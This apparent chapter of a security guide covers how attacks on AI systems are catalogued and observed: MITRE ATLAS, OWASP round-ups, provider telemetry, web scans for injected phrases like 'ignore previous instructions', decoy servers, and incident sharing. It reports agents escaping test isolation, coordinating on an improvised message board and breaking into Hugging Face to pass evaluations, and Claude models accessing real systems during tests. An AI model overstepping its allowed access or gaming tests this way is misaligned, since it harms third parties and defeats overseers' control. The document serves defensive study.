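The middle grade, "demonstrated", also doesn't distinguish easy attacks from hard ones. Finding OpenClaw's open control pages took only a search engine, while the ATLAS record of HiddenLayer's attack lists 18 steps and 17 different techniques. Some of that gap may come from how finely the writers divided the steps, but the two attacks probably wouldn't appeal equally to a criminal in a hurry. Since attackers prefer the easiest method that works, defenders could better predict which attacks they will face soon from the skill and time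 each one requires than from the "demonstrated" grade.

A technique with no known criminal use can be exploited very soon. Criminals used the Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017 within a day of its disclosure. Users of popular software should probably worry more about a demonstrated attack on it that is detailed enough to copy than about a "realized" technique last known to have been used years ago against something quite different.

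### How a technique gets in, and how its grade changes

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study for ATLAS, and Cunningham and Dotter describe new website forms for doing so. MITRE runs a separate channel for organisations that want to report incidents without publishing them. Much of the recent material came from a project MITRE ran with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. By May 2026, the project had helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

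The maintainers of a register first have to break a reported attack into steps. If an existing technique covers a step, they record the attack as another example of that technique, and they add a new entry only when no existing technique fits. MITRE states this rule for ATT&CK. It asks contributors to search the existing entries before submitting, and it uses many submissions to strengthen those entries. The rule keeps the register a list of methods rather than events. It also means that a sensational attack may add little to the register if the attacker did nothing new.

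The one-click attack on OpenClaw was a new and alarming combination of steps, at least one of which had been in the ATLAS register for months. The user first opens a malicious link, a familiar way into ordinary computers. The attacker's script then switches off the setting that makes OpenClaw ask before running dangerous commands. ATLAS already listed changing an agent's configuration as a technique. Finally, the script gets the agent to run commands outside its container.

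ATLAS releases used to be irregular but are now monthly. MITRE also has a faster process for urgent cases, the rapid-response report, and the OpenClaw investigation was evidently the first of these. It appeared six days after the date MITRE gives for HiddenLayer's attack and 15 days after the date for the exposed control pages. That is quick for an analysis of four attacks, and leaving three entries "still under investigation" is a reasonable trade-off for the speed. The same delay would have been far too long for Langflow, but a technique register isn't meant to replace an urgent warning about a particular flaw.

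A monthly release may not contain new material, either. The July 2026 data file lists 27 May as its last modification date, the same date CyberDefenders gives for the May release. Unless MITRE neglected to update the field, the techniques had not changed for two months.

Grades should change as evidence arrives, so somebody has to keep checking them, as prompt injection shows. MITRE's OpenClaw table grades direct, indirect and "triggered" injection, where the instructions stay inactive until a later event, all as "demonstrated". That looks too low for direct injection. MITRE may not regard the Twitter users who hijacked the GPT-3 bot as threat actors, but the Grok thief of May 2026 plainly was one, and that theft is good evidence for grading direct injection as "realized".

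It wouldn't settle the matter for the furniture shop, which is worried about indirect injection through a customer's email. Grouping the variants hides the difference the shop cares about, so it should look up the grade of the sub-technique and then read the cases behind it. It should also note which release it used. Each record in the July file has only one modification date, which covers any kind of change, and nearly all the opening entries share the same date. To find out when a grade rose, an analyst has to compare old copies of the file.

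### OWASP's quarterly round-ups

The OWASP GenAI Security Project publishes a journalistic round-up of new attacks, which began as a semi-regular blog and has come out every quarter in 2026. The project matches each case with categories from its own top-ten lists of risks for language-model applications and for agents, and adds CVE identifiers where they exist, but it does not grade the evidence.

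The round-up for the first quarter of 2026 came out on 14 April with eight entries. Claw Times summarised them, and SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* adds details on three. Sorting the entries by what happened gives this:

| Entry | What happened | Real attack on an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican government breach | Attackers used Claude and other AI tools to break into government systems | No, AI was the tool |
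| OpenClaw inbox deletion | An agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox | No attacker reported |
| Meta internal agent leak | An agent exposed data because of a failure in its privileges or configuration | No attacker reported |
| Vertex AI "Double Agent" | Researchers found that an agent on Google's platform could abuse its default permissions | No, a research finding |
| Claude Code leak | Source code leaked, and a malware campaign used it as a lure | Unclear |
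| Mercor and LiteLLM | Compromised versions of LiteLLM led to a breach at Mercor, a supplier of AI training data | Yes |
| Flowise flaw | Attackers exploited a published flaw in a tool for building AI agents | Yes |
| GrafanaGhost | An indirect prompt injection could extract data through Grafana's AI features | Apparently a research finding |

Only two of the eight are clearly hostile attacks on AI systems. Claw Times says that somebody "exploited" the Vertex AI platform, but SC Media describes what researchers found an agent could do. An analyst who read only Claw Times might well have recorded the Vertex AI case as a third hostile attack.

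Claw Times also quotes OWASP's conclusion that the quarter showed a clear transition from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation. Eight hand-picked cases can't support that conclusion, because OWASP would have to choose cases by the same rules in two periods and compare how many involved real attackers. The project says its list isn't exhaustive, so the fact that the second-quarter edition had only six cases doesn't mean that attacks fell by a quarter. The two editions also overlap, since the first runs to 11 April and the second starts on 1 April.

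OWASP's entry on the Mexican government shows what the matching involves. From late December 2025 into January 2026, attackers used Claude and other AI tools to survey government networks and develop ways of breaking in. The operation exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP assigned the case to three categories:

- LLM06, Excessive Agency
- LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure
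- ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation (from the list for agents)

Each label loosely fits the incident, because an AI system acted with considerable freedom, sensitive information got out, and somebody misused tools. But these categories describe weaknesses in an organisation's own AI applications, and the weaknesses here were in the Mexican agencies' ordinary systems. If an agency had responded to "Excessive Agency" by restricting its own chatbots, this would not have affected the attack.

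The same labels would suit the furniture shop well. Its agent can access every customer's record, which is clearly excessive agency, and a hijacked agent would disclose sensitive information. The shop can act on the label by limiting the agent's access. How useful a mapping is depends on whether the AI system belonged to the victim or the attacker, and OWASP's categories don't record that.

The Mexican case fits more naturally in ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list the breach among the campaigns added to ATT&CK in October, about six months after OWASP's round-up. ATT&CK's regular releases are also roughly six months apart. OWASP's round-up gave security teams earlier notice, but they had to wait for ATT&CK to get the intruders' methods in a form they could compare with other break-ins.

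OWASP's labels also change over time. The first-quarter round-up used the 2025 edition of the list for language-model applications, and the third-quarter one used the 2026 edition. Anyone counting cases by category across the year should first check that a code such as LLM06 stands for the same risk in both editions.

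## Observing attacks directly: provider logs, web scans, decoys and indicators

Trackers and registers contain only what somebody reported, and many victims never notice an attack or don't report it. Defenders can also look for attacks directly. Model providers search their own logs, researchers scan the web for instructions aimed at AI systems, and security companies run decoy servers to see who tries to break in. All three methods produce indicators that other defenders can search for.

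### Telemetry from model providers

A company that runs a model for customers can record every request and answer, along with the account, payment method and network address behind each request. Engineers call these records telemetry.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help them attack other targets, so the study can't show how often people attack AI systems. It is still a good example of how a provider turns logs into threat intelligence.

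Automated detectors and human investigators found the accounts. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques in each summary and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK register. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

These percentages cover only the attackers Anthropic caught, and leave out banned accounts with too little information to map. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from about 34% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are getting more out of AI, but concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also say the number of attackers is growing, which a change in shares can't show.

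The risk rating adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage, so it doesn't measure harm either. Someone who wrote working malware with Claude can get a high score even if Anthropic has no evidence that they used the malware.

Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, so the two publications aren't independent sources for them.

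Matching activity to a list of techniques also loses information. The attackers behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 techniques and got the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more techniques. The spies stood out because their software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. MITRE added techniques involving AI to ATT&CK in October 2026, four months after Guru and colleagues pointed out the gap.

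A provider can have a complete log and still miss an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud in which Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks for fake profiles on dating apps. The operator's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. Providers also can no longer observe attackers who switch to another company's model or run their own.

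Another company's telemetry can sometimes fill part of the gap. Anthropic saw a suspected Russian espionage group use Claude throughout its operations, one of which infected guests' devices through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had already described that method in July 2026.

Some of this misuse starts with the theft of an AI customer's API key, the password that software uses to access a model. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole companies' API keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If someone stole the furniture shop's key, the shop's model provider might notice the unusual requests before the shop did.

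### Distillation as an observed attack

Provider logs are especially useful for detecting model extraction, because the attack consists of queries. Anthropic says seven Chinese AI companies have covertly used Claude's answers to train their own models since February 2026. It calls this "illicit distillation" to distinguish it from normal distillation.

A single coding request looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a rival developer, so Anthropic examines many accounts together. It uses metadata and irregular activity to help link accounts to proxy services, which resell access to Claude through thousands of accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards. It also uses classifiers to detect requests designed to extract training material, and its investigators try to identify the company behind a group of accounts.

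The most valuable material is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Anthropic withholds the full text and sends the customer a coded reference, which its servers use to retrieve the reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. This is clearly an attack on confidentiality, whatever one thinks of training on answers that a customer has paid for. Another developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

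Anthropic gives these totals for five of the seven companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The campaigns can't simply be ranked by total exchanges because they ran for such different lengths of time. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with 250,000 for Moonshot if that campaign lasted the full three months. The exchanges also served different purposes. Moonshot, for instance, secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these for training.

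Identifying who was responsible is harder. Some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared proxy doesn't identify the company behind a request. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its conclusions and describes each company's methods in detail, but outsiders can't inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported. The agencies' statement adds weight to the accusation, but it may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

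Purchased conversations are the hardest to detect. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on ordinary users' conversations with Claude through other companies' apps, which logged and sold them. The original requests were genuine, so nothing in them would have looked like extraction.

### Searching the web for hidden instructions

Researchers can study indirect prompt injection without a provider's logs when the instructions are on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest detailed count, from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

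The researchers collected typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", generated variations and searched for all 3,963 of them. Because a match could be just a tutorial or news story about prompt injection, two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and inspected examples, checking individual cases when a group was ambiguous. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches, on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million pages searched.

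They found another 3,312 injections through Shodan and Censys, a similar search engine. Because they searched those services for the phrases themselves, the extra cases help describe injections but not how common they are. The combined collection breaks down as follows, with some injections counted under more than one purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Example of what the text asks for |
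|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system's work | 8,894 | Random numbers |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | No training on this content |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | A particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Some new task |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | Only positive reviews |
| Stealing information | 13 | The system's hidden instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, so more than half of the injections would count as attacks. But nearly all of the disruptive injections are requests for nonsense, and a site owner who feeds random numbers to an unwanted scraper is arguably defending the site. A stricter count would include only the 157 injected commands, such as orders to delete a database, and the 13 attempts to steal information. Together these make up about 1% of the collection. Adding the promotional injections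 raises the share to about 11%.

Google's threat analysts found similar results in Common Crawl. Each monthly snapshot contained two to three billion pages, with no social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that the analysts searched for known prompt injection patterns, then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. Most of the injections looked like pranks or experiments. Some pages contained instructions for an AI assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought this unlikely to work.

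Google also found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell whether cases rose from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google didn't estimate how common injections are on the web.

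They say the same of Palo Alto Networks' threat researchers, Unit 42, who looked for injections in their company's telemetry. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42's findings, published on 3 March 2026, cover 22 techniques for building injections. The findings include what Unit 42 describes as its first observed case of an attacker trying to get an advert past an AI reviewer. Unit 42's article also shows why people need to check what scanners flag. It opens with a warning, evidently meant for AI systems, not to follow the commands below, and a simple phrase search could flag the article itself.

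Criminals use the method for money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. The attackers raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would find them, and hid instructions on the pages where people couldn't see them. One site posed as software documentation and ran a payment scam.

Finding an injection doesn't show that it works. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they found on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page, which was supplied in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction 3.9% of the time when given plain text (8% for small models). The rate fell to 1.1% when they were given the page's HTML, probably because the code shows that the text is hidden. It was only 0.2% with the full server response, but about a quarter of those attempts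 failed outright, mostly because the input was too long. An agent that can send emails or make payments may behave quite differently from a model writing a summary.

Scans are also better at finding long-lived injections than short-lived ones. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. That figure overstates the share of all injections that last a year, because one that appeared for only a week had little chance of being in the October snapshot. Scans are therefore much more likely to miss a criminal who removes the text after use than a site owner who leaves the same line up for years.

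A site can also show an injection only to certain AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. The phrase list misses new wordings and most other languages. The scan would also miss the fraudster's message to the furniture shop, because private emails aren't on the public web.

### Decoy AI servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is worth investigating. Several teams have built decoys that imitate Ollama, a popular program for running models on your own hardware. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and many owners leave it open to the internet.

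The decoy has to look like a working model without giving intruders a machine they could use. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) do this with prewritten answers. Their decoy returns a believable list of models or a stock reply, and records what the visitor tried to do without carrying it out. The operating system also blocks outgoing connections, so an intruder couldn't use the machine to attack others even if the decoy had a bug. An attacker can detect the decoy by asking a question that requires reasoning, although Hammouchi and Lenzini expect few to try.

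In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) went further by adding realistic delays, and one version of their decoy could do simple sums. They ran four decoys for 84 days from June to September 2026 and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 network addresses. About 79% were only for the software version or the available models. Attackers request this information when choosing targets, but ordinary internet scanners request it too.

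Far fewer requests were clearly hostile. Some visitors tried to reach cloud passwords and private keys by entering file paths where the decoy expected a model's name. Others tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency. In 27 requests, somebody tried to create models with instructions that asked for a Bitcoin donation.

Other teams have published their own totals:

| Decoys run by | Period | Count |
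|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 "attack sessions" |
| Pillar Security | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 "attack sessions" |
| Zenity | Includes April and May 2026 | Nearly 10,000 "attack attempts" |
| Elzer and colleagues | June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests |

Adding these figures together or reading them as a trend would be a mistake. Two addresses produced 80,469 of GreyNoise's sessions, or 88%, within eleven days. They mostly sent harmless questions, such as how many states the US has, probably to find out which model would answer. GreyNoise suspects a professional attacker, because both addresses had a history of exploiting other flaws. The "attack" total also includes sessions from a smaller campaign, probably run by security researchers. Pillar's count, reported by Techzine, covers some of the same weeks, so the same scanners may appear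 in both.

A decoy's design also affects how many requests it receives. The basic version built by Elzer and colleagues received more than twice as many requests as the more realistic one, although about the same number of addresses contacted each. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the whole dataset. Counting addresses is therefore more reliable than counting requests, but one attacker can use many addresses.

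Decoys reveal more about attackers' methods and speed. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers tried to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM within five days of its disclosure. LiteLLM often serves as a gateway to several model providers, so it holds valuable keys. In another case, somebody mistook one of Zenity's decoys for free computing power and connected an AI hacking agent to it. Zenity could read the agent's instructions, which told it to attack a French online shop for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission.

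Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, may describe real criminals using prompt injection. Attackers sent requests to decoys that imitated agent software, and the decoys contacted an internet address that the attackers controlled. The attackers could then tell that their command had run, even though they couldn't see its output. Some attackers then installed a cryptocurrency miner. But Wiz recorded the commands without the prompts, and the prompt in its article is a reconstruction, so it is hard to rule out that the attackers got in through an ordinary software flaw.

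A decoy mostly attracts people who search the whole internet for easy targets, but someone who wants the furniture shop's customer list will email the shop's real agent. Hammouchi and Lenzini plant fake keys and watch for anyone using them. The shop could similarly add an invented customer to its database, with an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would suggest that someone had taken the record.

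### From an exact match to a similar one

Provider investigations and decoys both produce indicators of compromise. The simplest indicator for a malicious model file is its hash. Krawczyk and colleagues list four hashes for files from two Hugging Face repositories that the security company ReversingLabs investigated.

An exact hash, such as SHA-1, stops matching a file after even the smallest change to it. The SHA-1 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6, but changing "dog" to "cog" produces a hash that begins de9f2c7f. The suspected Russian group in Anthropic's report had automated such changes. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt the files until they went undetected.

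A similarity hash gives similar files similar codes. The usual way to compare two binary codes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. Suppose a known malicious model has the code 10110010 and an analyst checks two new files:

| File | Code | Hamming distance from the malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10111010 | 1 |
| B | 01011010 | 4 |

File A's code differs from the malicious model's only in the fifth digit. If the analyst treats a distance of two or less as a match, file A deserves a closer look and file B doesn't. Real systems need much longer codes, because eight digits produce too many false matches. Of the 256 possible codes, 37 are within two digits of the malicious model's, so about one unrelated file in seven would match by chance if codes were evenly spread.

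Krawczyk and colleagues describe two hashing methods, TLSH and deep hashing. TLSH, which malware analysts already use, condenses a file's contents into a short digest. Deep hashing converts features of the model itself, such as its weights or structure, into a binary code.

Both could struggle with models. Thousands of honest developers adapt the same few open models, so a backdoored version may look very much like the harmless ones. Malicious code can also be a tiny part of a file that is otherwise identical to a legitimate model. Comparing only the executable part would probably work better in that case.

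Network addresses are easy to share but go out of date. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce four that the security company NSFOCUS linked to malicious models. The last recorded attack from one was in 2019, and from another in 2022. The other two belong to research networks and have no recorded attack date. Blocking all four could do more harm than good.

The tools behind an attack can leave longer-lasting traces. In the smaller campaign it recorded, GreyNoise saw attacks from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same fingerprint in the format of their requests. The attackers also used callback domains from a public security-testing service to check whether a target had responded. Wiz saw similar callbacks months later, as did Elzer and colleagues. Such callbacks are a useful warning sign, although honest testers use them too.

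Injected phrases are less reliable. More than half of the Common Crawl matches that Khodayari and colleagues checked were false alarms, and their search couldn't count the injections it missed. The evidence for each kind of indicator looks like this:

| Indicator | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Exact hashes of malicious model files | Taken from real files on Hugging Face |
| Addresses, callback domains and request fingerprints | Observed in attacks on decoys |
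| Injected phrases | Tested on 1.2 billion web addresses, with many false alarms |
| TLSH and similar hashes | Established for ordinary malware, proposed for AI models |
| Deep hashes of models and datasets | Proposed for AI threat intelligence |
| Suspicious weights, outputs or training data | Proposed, with testing left to future work |

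## Confidential sharing and duties to report

If a fraudster's email tricks the furniture shop's agent into revealing fifty addresses, the best evidence of the attack is in the shop's own logs, which web scans and decoys can't reach. The owner has good reasons to keep that evidence private. Customers might sue or shop elsewhere, and a description detailed enough to help other shops could also help other fraudsters.

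The founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) write in SC Media that companies are often reluctant to explain what went wrong because doing so could create legal liability or expose sensitive information. They recommend anonymous reports that explain what the AI agent did and which safeguards failed. AIUC has a commercial interest in incident data, but a company's lawyer would probably raise the same concern about liability.

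AI developers also leave incidents undisclosed. In September 2026, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Less than two weeks after the admission, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) reported six more incidents and an update to OpenAI's rules for reporting such behaviour.

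Confidential exchanges try to overcome this reluctance by hiding the reporter's name, and laws try to overcome it by requiring some reports. So far, though, defenders have learned most from companies that chose to publish details of attacks, as they did after an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on those models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, while looking for ways to pass the test. This was a security incident even though no person told the agents to do it, because they obtained private data and credentials from a live system.

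The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dates of contacts between the companies come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
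| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI asks whether it is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learns that the agents had used them in the attack |
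| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

OpenAI had seen warning signs about seven weeks before the alert on 19 July, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know that the message board existed or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

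OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

Hugging Face's disclosure was useful even though it didn't identify the attacker. In it, the company advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. It also advised other companies to have an open-weight model ready on their own machines before an attack. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded events.

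Only OpenAI had the logs that could connect the attack to its own test. The disclosure incorrectly suggested that the attacker's model was either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

Fortune (2026) reported that some executives at AI companies wanted more information than OpenAI's first announcement gave, including an explanation of how the model had justified its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it 36 days after the announcement. The delay is understandable, since investigators were still finding affected services and the software's makers needed time to fix the flaws.

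The report revised OpenAI's first account, which said the agents had gone to extreme lengths to obtain test solutions (OpenAI, 2026). By August, OpenAI had found that most of the agents already had the correct answer. Many kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Another developer could use that finding, which is more specific than anything in the July announcement, to remove impossible tasks or teach agents to stop when they get stuck.

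Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face published a reconstruction on 27 July, then corrected the length of the attack, the description of the datasets and the role of third parties. A tracker that never revises its summaries, like the OECD's, would keep these errors.

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had informed the US government. When The National (2026) asked, the FBI declined to comment, and neither the White House's cyber office nor OpenAI had answered by publication. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the case still raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

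### What Anthropic found when it looked

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching records of its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest case known at that point was from April.

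Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside testing company's environment had an open connection. Claude reached real systems while trying to complete simulated hacking exercises. In the most serious case, it obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company's database.

Anthropic told the testing company and tried to notify all three victims on 27 July, then published its account three days later. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed the attacks. They couldn't have reported them even with a promise of anonymity, so the only useful record was in the attacker's logs. Developers' searches of their own records are therefore especially valuable when a test goes wrong.

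The July search missed some runs that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had found while collecting records for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to examine. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, and the first scan could have discarded something important.

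In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' alignment (whether they behave as intended). After further tests, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

This supports a recommendation in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which advises governments on risks to the financial system. AIUC says investigators should rely on records of inputs, tool use, permissions and actions, and treat a model's explanation of its reasoning as unverified. The explanation is still worth keeping, because OpenAI and Anthropic both learned a lot from comparing it with what their agents did.

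Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses the lessons to recommend practices for outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It says these companies should block internet access by default, check the isolation before each test, make sure the task is solvable, and monitor the model continuously. In prompts, they should tell the model not to access the internet instead of claiming that it can't. A testing company can use this advice without seeing any victim's private data.

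Both developers also brought in outside investigators. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own report on the OpenAI incident on 26 August. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to staff and confidential records for at least eight weeks. Such reviews let outsiders check a company's account without making every record public, but they depend on the company granting access.

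### What MITRE and SAFE would share

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative is a confidential alternative to publishing. When the initiative launched in October 2024, MITRE invited anyone to report an attack on an AI system or an accident involving one (MITRE, 2024). MITRE considers each submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives protected, anonymised reports, so a company that contributes a report may not receive any in return.

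According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), the form covers the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. MITRE uses STIX 2.1, a standard format that lets security tools exchange threat information. Before distribution, MITRE removes sensitive information and keeps the technical details. For the furniture shop, that would ideally mean removing its name and its customers' addresses while keeping the fact that the agent obeyed an email and could open every customer's record.

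Removing too much detail would make the report useless, but a distinctive report might identify the victim even without a name. If only one furniture shop uses a particular refund agent, describing the agent in detail would identify the shop.

MITRE doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received or passed on, or whether any led to a new defence, so outsiders can't judge how well the exchange works. The wider project also produced public case studies for ATLAS. One covers ShadowRay, in which attackers spent seven months exploiting a weakness in Ray, software for running AI workloads across many machines. Security scans had left out the weakness because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. The attackers stole data and computing power, and the estimated cost of the hijacked machines was almost $1 billion. The case showed other Ray users that a clean scan didn't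 prove they were safe, but Colter and colleagues don't say that the information came through the confidential channel.

A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), explains more fully how members would investigate incidents together. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced it on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face helped draft it with NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open security tools for AI.

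Under the proposal, a company could report an incident or near miss confidentially. SAFE would help notify affected organisations, look for the same failure elsewhere and turn its findings into defences. These could include tests, detection rules and sample configurations for other companies to reuse. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that investigators would ask whether an outside cloud, testing, data or software supplier had undermined a safeguard the company relied on. That question would have been very relevant to Anthropic's incidents.

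Investigators could also ask members to preserve prompts, tool calls, software versions, permissions and a full timeline. The furniture shop might then learn that its agent had the same weakness as another shop's and receive a test to confirm it. However, SAFE was still a proposal in September, a month after its launch. It had listed the products it intended to make but had not shown that members would submit the evidence needed to make them.

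### Why an attack that failed is worth reporting

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that near misses could be the most valuable part of such an exchange. He says that when an agent tests a boundary and fails, nobody publishes the event, although other companies running similar agents need to know about it.

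Suppose twenty furniture shops use the same filter on outgoing mail. Over a year, fraudsters hijack the shops' AI agents 200 times, and the filter blocks the stolen data in 190 cases. If the shops report only security incidents, an analyst sees ten thefts that all got past the filter and might advise the shops to abandon it. If they also report near misses, the analyst sees that the filter stopped 95% of the attempts and can study how the other ten differed.

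The warning signs at OpenAI in May could have been similarly valuable. A short confidential notice that agents were finding unexpected ways to communicate might have prompted other developers to check their own tests. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the significance of what it saw, and it evidently didn't.

In its submission, AIUC suggests recording the source of the failure, the harm caused or avoided, how long detection took, and which control prevented or limited the loss. Those fields would let an analyst compare failed attacks with successful ones and would discourage vague reports that an agent "behaved unexpectedly".

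Both SAFE and AIUC's founders cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots and others confidentially report incidents and near misses. The comparison is helpful but leaves out an important incentive. A US pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. SAFE would leave companies' existing legal obligations in place and, as a private exchange, couldn't protect them from regulators or lawsuits. Confidentiality might persuade companies to report minor failures, but it probably won't persuade companies that expect to be sued.

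Recipients may also get too many reports. A shop whose filter blocks thousands of nearly identical emails should send one report with a count, plus any case where the attacker tried something new.

### What the law requires

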